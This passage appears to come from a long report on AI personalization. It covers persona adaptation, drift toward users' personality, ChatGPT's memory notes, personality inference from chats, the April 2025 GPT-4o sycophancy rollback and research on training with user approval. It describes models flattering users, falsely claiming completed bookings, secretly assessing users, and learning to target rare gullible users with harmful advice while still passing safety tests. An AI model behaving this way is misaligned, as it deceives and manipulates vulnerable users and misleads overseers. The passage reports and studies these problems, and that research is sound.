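In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) compared giving an assistant a label for the customer's personality trait with telling it to adapt to the customer's behavior. They generated 9,000 conversations in which one model played a customer booking a hotel or restaurant and another played the assistant. Each customer had one strong trait, such as neuroticism or its opposite. The assistant received no information about the customer's personality in a third of the conversations, was given the trait label in another third, and was told to adapt to the customer's behavior in the rest. Two other models then judged which of two assistants the customer would have found more satisfying, and scored each one's truthfulness from 1 to 5.

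| Simulated customer | Label vs. no adaptation, % preferring each | Behavior vs. no adaptation, % preferring each | Truthfulness: none / behavior / label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotic | 64–35 | 68–31 | 4.54 / 4.27 / 4.22 |
| Extraverted | 73–26 | 60–36 | 4.52 / 4.20 / 3.93 |
| Introverted | 38–55 | 62–30 | 4.88 / 4.86 / 4.79 |
| Disagreeable | 32–68 | 55–44 | 4.55 / 4.37 / 4.51 |
| Average of all ten | 57–39 | 60–35 | 4.71 / 4.61 / 4.54 |

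The judges preferred both kinds of adaptation to none, but adapted assistants made more claims that the booking data didn't support. For neurotic customers, who most resemble the accountant, the assistant offered more reassurance and was less accurate. Unsupported reassurance may harm an anxious person even if it pleases her. The label also made the final booking fit a neurotic customer's requirements slightly less well than no adaptation did (3.83 against 3.97), while responding to behavior made it fit slightly better (4.09).

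The label backfired badly with disagreeable customers, because Qwen3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to hostility with hostility, although the third model, GPT-4o, did not. All three models are old by now, and newer ones may handle such a label better. More generally, the label helped most when the customer's behavior already made the trait obvious, so the assistant had the least need for it. Introverted customers showed so few signs of introversion that the judges couldn't detect it better than chance, and with these customers the label worked worse than no adaptation.

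With the label, the success rate rose from 78% to 83% for restaurant bookings but fell from 92% to 89% for hotel bookings. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues think the results differed because restaurants leave more room for taste, but two kinds of booking aren't enough to test this.

No real customers took part. To check the model judges, people compared 175 pairs of conversations, with two people judging each pair. They agreed with the models 59% of the time and with each other only 47% of the time. So the models did about as well as human onlookers, but onlookers have to guess what a customer would feel.

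### Letting users adjust the personality

Users can also choose the assistant's personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy, subservience and neuroticism. Each person talked through three problems: a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team project with an idle colleague. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one after every exchange.

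The settings depended on the problem. People always wanted a helpful assistant, but for the nightmare most also wanted an engaging and thoughtful one. For the team project, most ended with high settings only for helpfulness and decency. Many changed their minds during the conversation, especially about the nightmare, where 63% moved sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot's replies. A person's traits presumably stayed the same over the hour of conversations, so a fixed profile would have missed these changes. The accountant, for example, might want a warm assistant when she can't sleep and a blunt one when she checks her budget.

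Participants' trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5, 0.28 points higher than the trust in AI they had reported beforehand. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that interacting with the system increased trust. But the earlier rating was of AI in general, while the later one was of a particular chatbot they had just used for an hour. No comparison group used the same chatbot with a fixed personality, so the sliders may have contributed nothing to the increase. The study also didn't examine whether anyone handled stress or led a team better afterward. Control over the assistant may be worth having for its own sake, though some participants couldn't tell the difference when they moved a slider by a notch or two.

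### Drift toward the user's personality

A chatbot can move toward the user's personality without a profile, a slider or an instruction. A language model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's tone and its own earlier replies. If the user is gloomy, a reply that fits the conversation may be a little gloomy too, and it then influences the next one. The model's training text probably encourages this, because people in conversation unconsciously imitate each other (the chameleon effect).

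Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, measured this drift in seven models that are now old. They ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each. Another model played a user with an exaggerated personality, such as "Chronically Cynical", in situations like asking for a refund. The chatbot answered a 50-item personality questionnaire before the conversation and again after ten replies, the second time with the conversation in its prompt.

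The chatbots' scores generally shifted toward the user's. Across the models, the correlation between the user's score and the shift in the chatbot's score averaged .38 for agreeableness, .34 for conscientiousness and .31 for extraversion. It was weakest for emotional stability, so a user's anxiety had little effect on the chatbot's own stability score. But the chatbot became more agreeable when the user was less stable (the correlation between the user's stability and the shift in the chatbot's agreeableness was −.30). If this carries over to real users, the accountant's worry would make her assistant more accommodating when she might need it to disagree with her.

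Most of the drift happened early. In longer conversations with one of the models, extraversion and emotional stability settled within five exchanges and conscientiousness within about ten. Xing and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by instructing GPT-4o mini not to imitate the user or be influenced by the user's personality. This didn't significantly reduce the drift, though an instruction to imitate the user strengthened it.

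A questionnaire measures a chatbot's adaptation to its user only indirectly. A model that has just read a gloomy conversation may give gloomier answers about itself even if its advice was no gloomier. The transcripts show some change in wording, though. With a relentlessly optimistic user, one chatbot began by offering to "take a closer look" at some software's features and later wrote "I love your energy!"

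Xing and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 600 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini answered the questionnaire as if it had been the chatbot, and also estimated each user's traits from the transcript. Users and chatbots again resembled each other, most clearly in extraversion (.38), but the shifts were smaller. The same model rated both sides from the same text, which weakens this check, because a lively conversation could make both seem extraverted. The link between unstable users and agreeable chatbots also disappeared. The researchers think this is because the dataset excluded toxic conversations, but real anxious users may not have this effect on chatbots.

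The accountant can remove the drift by starting a new conversation, as long as the assistant carries nothing over from the old one.

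## ChatGPT's memory and the inference of personality from conversations

ChatGPT has carried information from one chat to the next since OpenAI launched its memory feature in April 2024. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the notes this memory held about real users. Many of the notes concern users' wishes and fears, but none is a personality score. Other researchers have tried to infer personality scores directly from conversations, and their success has depended heavily on what the conversations were about.

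### How ChatGPT saved a note

Suppose the accountant writes, "Help me with a cover letter. I keep putting it off because I'm terrified of making the wrong move." While it answers, ChatGPT's model can call several external tools, such as those for running code or making images. One of them, "bio", handles memory. The model sends it a sentence in its own words, perhaps "User is afraid of making the wrong career move." The tool saves the sentence under her account and returns a short confirmation, and the model goes on to help with the letter.

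When she asks for interview tips a week later, the model receives the stored sentence along with her question and may begin by reassuring her. In the original version of the feature, the model couldn't look up the chat about the cover letter. OpenAI's product announcement *Dreaming* compares using that version to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

Dash and colleagues found such notes in ChatGPT histories donated by participants, who had obtained copies using the right of access in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each message in these files links to the one before it. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmations, then followed the links back to the call that contained the stored sentence, and from there to the user's message.

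This produced 2,050 notes about 65 of the 80 participants, or about 32 each. In conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it saved roughly one note for every 11 user messages. All participants had at least 100 conversations, and nearly three-quarters were men, so the averages may not hold for other users.

### Notes that users didn't ask for

Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 of the notes ChatGPT saved, or 4%, followed a message containing such a phrase. They conclude that ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked.

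The search could miss some requests for notes and count other messages as requests by mistake. A user who writes "from now on, call me Sam" is asking for a note without using any of the listed phrases, while one who wants to "save money" isn't asking for one. The listed phrases are also all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even so, the true share of requested notes would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. OpenAI's documentation told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the practice was within the company's stated policy.

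OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the notes contained data in categories that the GDPR specially protects, most often health, and 35% of participants had a note about their health.

A larger share of the notes, 28%, contained some kind of personal data, such as a name or financial details. GPT-4o labeled the notes using the legal definitions. Two of the researchers labeled 100 notes themselves and agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. The share that legally counts as personal data may be higher, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a note about someone's taste in music if it is stored under their account.

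### What the psychological notes contain

GPT-4o also classified 52% of the notes as containing psychological information. The researchers adapted the seven categories for this information from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. These labels were more dependable, as they matched the human annotators' labels 93% of the time. The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because a note can belong to several categories.

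| Category | Share of psychological notes | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% | Wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16% | Wants to work on self-regulation |
| Emotions | 14% | Has felt lonely despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs, including values and self-image | 11% | Relies on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach |
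| Knowledge | 7% | Didn't know what a Gantt chart was |
| Perceptions | 7% | Finds that marijuana helps with slowing down |
| Non-literal communication | 2% | Compares own hair to a basket of bananas |

Most of these notes are less intimate than the 52% figure suggests. "Desires" covers any preference, so a note that someone likes short answers would count as psychological. Notes about emotions make up only about 7% of the whole collection, or roughly 150 notes, but a few of them could matter a great deal to the people they describe.

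### Whether the notes are accurate

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. It falls to 47% if the comparison uses only the message that triggered the memory. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy. For example, if the accountant once wrote "I'm not afraid of failure", the memory "User is afraid of failure" would score almost perfectly.

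In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may be accurate, because the judge couldn't see files that people had uploaded. Others inferred a little too much. When one participant asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but it would be riskier to infer "User has burnout" from "What are the symptoms of burnout?"

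### Why "fears failure" isn't a trait score

One of the notes recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Unlike a neuroticism score from the BFI-2, for which everyone answers the same questions, the note exists only because the subject came up. It doesn't indicate how strong the fear is or whether most people in the same position would share it. Someone equally fearful who used ChatGPT only for spreadsheets would have no such note, and an assistant would be wrong to infer from its absence that they were calm.

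Personality psychologists place characteristic adaptations between lasting traits and passing moods. These are the goals, plans and values that a person has developed in particular circumstances. Dash and colleagues place most of ChatGPT's psychological notes in this middle group. They put desires and intentions together at nearly 90% of these notes, but because the categories overlap, the true figure could be as low as 73%.

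The researchers say this is because broad, stable categories are enough for advertising platforms, while an assistant needs to know what someone is trying to do. The same information could help others influence that person. In the review by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, matching messages to people's goals and motives worked better than most other kinds of matching. A note that the accountant fears a bad career decision is a poor measure of neuroticism, but a recruiter or an employer would probably find it more useful than a neuroticism score.

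### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI has been moving ChatGPT's memory away from separate saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations, as well as the saved notes, in April 2025. It does this through a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that reads many chats and rewrites what ChatGPT remembers. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a more capable version, first for paying users in the United States, with free users to follow.

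The old notes went out of date, a fault the new process can correct. In OpenAI's example, a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past trip once the dates have passed. Similarly, ChatGPT might stop treating the accountant as afraid to leave her job after she has left it. OpenAI says the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with changes, but none of these tests measures whether the system draws fair conclusions about someone's character.

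Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary leaves some details out, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original information. To remove every record of her fear of failure, the accountant would have to delete the chat where she mentioned it, any saved note, and any file or email that contains it.

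Repeating the study on the new system would be harder. The researchers could trace each old note to one message, but a summary that combines months of conversation has no single source message. Some of its statements may be accurate generalizations that the user never stated.

Dash and colleagues also estimated what ChatGPT could have stored if it had taken notes on everything. As part of a tool for rewording revealing questions, they trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. They then ran these models on thousands of messages, most of which had produced no note. The share of notes with psychological content rose modestly, from 52% to between 55% and 59%, but the number of notes would be much larger.

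### Low, medium or high from 62,090 chats

A company that wanted trait scores could try to calculate them from users' conversations. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, using 62,090 ChatGPT chats donated by 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who also took a standard personality test. The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to place each person at one of three levels on each trait.

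News coverage focused on the highest accuracy. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that it reached 61%, with good results for agreeableness and emotional stability and poor ones for conscientiousness. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the three levels contain equal numbers of people, random guessing is right 33% of the time and 61% is impressive, but if 55% of people are at the medium level, a program that always answers "medium" is right 55% of the time.

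Cögendez and colleagues claim more cautiously that their models beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they didn't. They highlight extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This increase is relative, so from a baseline of 33%, accuracy would rise to 48%, and the model would still be wrong about more than half of the people.

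An accuracy of 48% would still be good by the standards of this field. It corresponds to a correlation of about .47 with the questionnaire, if both sets of scores follow bell curves and the three levels are equally large. But it applies to one trait and one kind of chat, and with five traits and many topics, some pairings will do well partly by luck.

The two press accounts differ on which traits the models predicted best. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism, while the other names agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite end of neuroticism). Both could be right if one ranked the traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline. Most people rate themselves as fairly agreeable, for instance, so a model can often be right about agreeableness by giving nearly everyone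 the same answer.

Much of an accuracy figure can be due to chance. In Zhu and colleagues' interview study, described earlier, the best model gave the correct level of neuroticism for 37% of people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only .058. Together, these two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 33% accuracy.

### Ordinary requests and personal questions

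The clearest evidence on why results vary comes from Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, an experiment in which 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, one was told to get to know the user, and one was told to find out the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the transcript three times, and the researchers compared the average with the person's scores on the BFI-2 questionnaire.

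The table compares these results with those of three other studies in which models estimated traits without special training for the task. The last column converts the correlations into the share of people whom the model would place on the correct side of the average, using the formula from the section on questionnaires.

| What the model read | Correlation with questionnaire | On the correct side |
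|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant (Peters and colleagues) | .12 on average (.00 to .21) | 54% |
| Chat with a bot getting to know the user (Peters and colleagues) | .22 on average (.07 to .37) | 57% |
| Chat with a bot assessing personality (Peters and colleagues) | .44 on average (.25 to .64) | 65% |
| Interview about recent experiences (Zhu and colleagues) | .25 for the best trait | 58% |
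| Facebook posts (Peters and Matz) | .29 on average (.22 to .33) | 59% |
| Twenty short guided chats (Matšenas and colleagues) | .46 on average (.38 to .58) | 65% |

The Facebook figures come from *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, in which Peters and Matz (2023) gave people's status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Peters and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference between .12 and .44 must come from how the chatbot behaved, not who used it. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals little about the person making it, whereas the answer to "What do you do when a plan falls apart?" bears on conscientiousness and neuroticism, and a chatbot can follow it up. Telling people to have a natural conversation, rather than to use the chatbot however they liked, made no detectable difference.

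Matšenas and colleagues based their whole procedure on this idea. They wrote four questions for each trait, such as how the person had handled a recent mistake, and let a chatbot ask follow-up questions for up to ten messages. Their correlations are similar to those of the assessing chatbot, but with only 33 participants, the true correlation for neuroticism, which they estimated at .44, could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .7.

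Zhu and colleagues used interviews in which people talked about their own emotional and social experiences, which should have helped the models infer personality. Yet across 518 interviews and three models, the highest correlation for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness. No model exceeded .15 for any other trait, including neuroticism.

The questionnaire is probably part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' estimates with scores on the short BFI-10. If its reliability was .53, the figure calculated earlier for two average items, the same estimates would have correlated at about .32 with the longer BFI-2, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

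The choice of interviews may explain more. The participants came from studies of how people adjust to difficult or changing circumstances, such as illness or stress at work, and the interviewers followed a script about recent events. A calm person who has just had a terrible month will talk about distress, and so will an anxious person, so a model that reads only this interview can't easily tell them apart. The script also didn't allow questions that might have helped. The models' age is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4 is older than the models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

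In the interview study, longer texts helped only up to a point. Estimates based on about 100 words were nearly worthless, and those based on about 1,000 words were better than those based on the full transcript. Cögendez and colleagues, however, found that longer chat histories improved accuracy. A chat history covers many days and subjects, while a longer interview may only add detail about the same difficult period.

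However, some of the text in a chat history isn't the user's own. People paste in emails from colleagues and drafts that an AI has polished. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers determined people's traits less accurately from writing that an AI had edited.

Current models may well do better than all of these. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that widely available models predicted personality at least as accurately as the people closest to someone. For comparison, friends' and partners' ratings in Soto and John's study had an average correlation of .56 with students' own scores. As the title suggests, the models worked from people's own thoughts rather than from practical requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

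### Hidden assessment

Peters and colleagues told the assessing chatbot to keep the conversation from feeling like an assessment and never to reveal that it was evaluating users. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not why. They found this chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one that was just getting to know them, and liked both better than the ordinary assistant. A company could therefore get much more accurate trait scores by adding a paragraph of instructions, and its users might enjoy the product more.

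According to Desmarais, the researchers who studied the ChatGPT logs consider the risk to any individual quite small but see major risks at large scale, such as propaganda campaigns. But applying a poor score to many users doesn't make it accurate. Suppose a campaign targets anxious people by picking the 10% of users with the highest inferred neuroticism. If the inference correlates .12 with a questionnaire, the average for ordinary assistant chats, this group will average only about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire. With the assessing chatbot's correlation of .44, the group will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it worth targeting. These figures don't show whether messages written for such a group would change anyone's mind.

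### Consistent scores that are wrong

A company might check its trait scores by running the model again to see whether the scores change. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the same interviews three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the runs ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. But the model's conscientiousness scores correlated at no more than .21 with what people reported about themselves.

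The two results are compatible because a model can make the same mistake every time. *LEX-EC (2026)* gives examples of the shortcuts involved. In an introduction to an online class, one student mentioned playing sports and spending time with friends and family, and the model predicted high extraversion. Another wrote only about work and courses, and the model predicted low extraversion because the post contained no "social or outgoing language". The model happened to be right about the second student. But people often mention friends in such introductions out of politeness, and a model that relies on these phrases will misjudge a shy student who does so, however many times it reads the post.

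Agreement between runs is also a much easier test than the retest reliability of a questionnaire. Soto and John's students answered the BFI-2 again after eight weeks, in a different mood and with different things on their minds, whereas GPT-4o mini scored the same text again. A fairer comparison would have it score two conversations with the same person, weeks apart and on different subjects. Researchers would still have to compare the scores with something outside the model, such as friends' ratings.

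Asking users whether the result seems right isn't a good substitute. Participants in Matšenas and colleagues' study saw their scores from the chatbot and from the questionnaire, and rated both about equally accurate, at 4 out of 5 on average. Yet the two sets of scores often differed, so some people must have accepted two different descriptions of themselves. If ChatGPT showed the accountant an inferred neuroticism score that was too high, she might well agree with it.

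## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

Users' approval is a poor check on a trait score, and training an assistant on it is also risky. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model many people were using in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The incident shows that training on approval can lead an assistant to flatter users even without a personality profile. GPT-4o was not a profiling product, and OpenAI didn't mention trait scores in either of its two explanations.

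### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. After a model learns from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. The model's behavior depends on the weight of each signal.

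The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In this early assessment, OpenAI didn't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

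The new version complimented people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model like this might have called the accountant brave if she had written that she was furious with her manager and wanted to walk out that afternoon.

Memory may have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

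Another account links sycophancy to user profiles. Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who recalled that developers first planned to let users see and edit the profiles that an assistant's memory had built up. Users objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the developers hid them. In the longer version in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, Parakhin says these reactions led to training that made the assistant extremely sycophantic. Willison says he was referring to Bing, while The Decoder says ChatGPT. A recollection on social media is weak evidence about the April update, and this account does not appear in OpenAI's explanations.

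### Why the tests missed the flattery

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, with good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said that launching it had been the wrong decision.

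The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on such ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

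OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. In its second explanation, three days later, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, add an optional trial phase, and treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even when user ratings are good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice if they never find out it was bad. A choice of personalities lets one user ask for bluntness, but it also lets another ask for more praise.

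### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the incident doesn't show the effect of approval alone. An experiment at Meta comes closer to doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. A separate model, trained on a million past replies, predicted which ones would earn a heart. All three versions also had reward signals for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

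The version that gave hearts the most weight received about 128 per 100,000 replies, 28% more than the roughly 100 received by the version that gave them no weight. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart-weighted version's helpfulness score, as judged by another model, fell by 16%.

The model also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts twice as often as the average reply. In the most heavily trained version, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some of these came when the user didn't want to leave. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval therefore encourages whatever tends to accompany approval in a given product, such as flattery or farewells, and doesn't always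 prolong conversations.

### How a profile can hide the problem

GPT-4o's flattery was probably easy to notice because it reached many people who disliked it. A model that could identify users who enjoy flattery could flatter only them. In a hypothetical case where 2% of users are susceptible to flattery, the other 98% would see none of it.

| Share of users who approve | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
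|---|---|---|
| The 98% | 80% | 60% |
| The 2% | 50% | 95% |
| Everyone, if all get the same kind of answer | 79.4% | 60.7% |

A model that can't distinguish the groups gets its highest approval rate, 79.4%, by giving everyone accurate advice. If it can distinguish them, flattering only the susceptible 2% raises the highest rate to 80.3% (0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 95%). Every susceptible user then gets flattery instead of accurate advice, but average approval rises by less than one percentage point.

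A company would need about 31,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and would then probably take it for an improvement. Reading a random sample of 100 answers might not help either, because the reader would find two flattering ones on average and have a 13% chance of finding none.

Targeting flattery raises approval only if the profile is quite informative. Flattering a susceptible user gains 45 points of approval and flattering anyone else loses 20, so flattery raises expected approval only when the user has more than a 31% chance of being susceptible. Suppose the susceptible users are the 2% who are highest in some trait, and that the trait and the profile's score for it both follow bell curves. If the score correlates .9 with the trait, anyone who scores about two standard deviations above average passes the threshold. If it correlates .22, like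 the traits inferred from interviews, a user would have to score about seven standard deviations above average, which practically nobody does. A saved note that the accountant always follows the assistant's advice might be informative enough.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn this strategy through training. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now outdated model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

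In one setting, users asked the assistant to book flights, hotels or tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

Another setting, which resembled therapy, came closer to personality profiling. Each request included an "AI memory" that listed the user's age, job, problem, habits of thought and character traits. Some simulated users had traits that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the rest properly. In one published conversation from this setting,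 a trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that it was "perfectly reasonable" to consider selling the pharmacy's medication to raise money.

The model could learn whom to target even when its memory didn't describe users' personalities. In one follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another follow-up, both groups opened with identical messages and had no memory entry, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Removing trait labels from a profile therefore wouldn't prevent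 targeting if anything else the model saw distinguished susceptible users.

The researchers tried two main safeguards. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

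Ordinary tests also failed to detect the targeting. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training. These tests use general questions and don't imitate the susceptible users. Another model could recognize the more blatant behavior when given conversations like those in the training data, but an outside evaluator may not have access to such conversations.

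No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would reward it in practice, but it does show that a model can learn during training to identify such users even if they are rare. Meta's experiment involved real users, but Han and colleagues compared average reactions and kinds of conversation, not how the model treated susceptible people.

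### When personal context makes a model more deferential

A company could also give a profile to a model that it hasn't trained to please particular users. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this with nine models and five datasets in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They had GPT-4o write 500 short descriptions of imaginary people, covering demographics, intelligence and Big Five traits. Each model answered the same requests with and without a randomly chosen description, and GPT-4o mini judged which answer showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

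| Personalized answer showed more | Personal advice | Moral judgment | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 66% | 64% | – |
| Hedging | 70% | 68% | – |
| Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 27% | 51% | – |
| Assignment of responsibility | – | 50% | – |
| Openness to the user's opinion | – | – | 70% |

The personalized answers were usually gentler but not always more deferential. When people asked for advice, the models were more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem. Personal context had no consistent effect on blame in moral disputes, but it made the models more open to the user's opinion in debates. Kelley and Riedl explain these differences by the model's role. An adviser can use personal information to diagnose a problem, while a peer can use it to find common ground.

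An assistant that challenges users more doesn't necessarily give better advice. If the accountant says that her manager ignores her, an assistant given her neuroticism score might reply that her anxiety makes her see it that way. That reply challenges her view, but it could easily be wrong about the manager. The judge in this study didn't check which view of the problem was correct.

Personality added little in the debate test. Kelley and Riedl tried different kinds of context with one model, Qwen3 235B, after a user had disagreed with it. The personalized answer was the more open one 84% of the time with demographics alone, and 83% to 85% of the time with full descriptions that included personality. Neutral text had no effect (50%).

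They also had two copies of this model argue for ten rounds. Giving one copy a description of its opponent didn't significantly change how often it switched sides. It gave in more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience, or pressed for something it wanted immediately that conflicted with its long-term goal. On factual questions, personalization did no consistent additional harm, because models gave in to the user's pushback regardless of who the user was.

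Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used conversations with real people instead of imaginary ones. Over two weeks, 38 American students each made about 90 ordinary requests to a chatbot. The researchers then gave five models personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with a student's chat history or a memory profile based on it. They measured how often the models avoided saying that the person asking had done anything wrong.

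With a memory profile, this kind of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1 with either the profile or the chat history. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after made-up conversations unrelated to the participant, so part of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation in the prompt.

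Kelley and Riedl used disputes from the same forum and found no change in blame, possibly because they rewrote the posts in neutral language, which would have removed much of the writer's case for being in the right. Their imaginary people may also have been less likely to draw sympathetic responses from the models than two weeks of real chats.

### PRISK: profiles and memories in 13 models

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared profiles with memories in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their evaluation, PRISK, gave 13 models a profile, excerpts from earlier conversations, both or neither. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotional state and preferences, but no Big Five scores.

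Some models mentioned the profile when it was irrelevant. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that GDP measures an economy much as crime statistics measure a city's safety. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant personal references, it scored 12 with a profile and nearly 100 with memories alone. GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 even with a profile, so having a profile doesn't always cause the problem.

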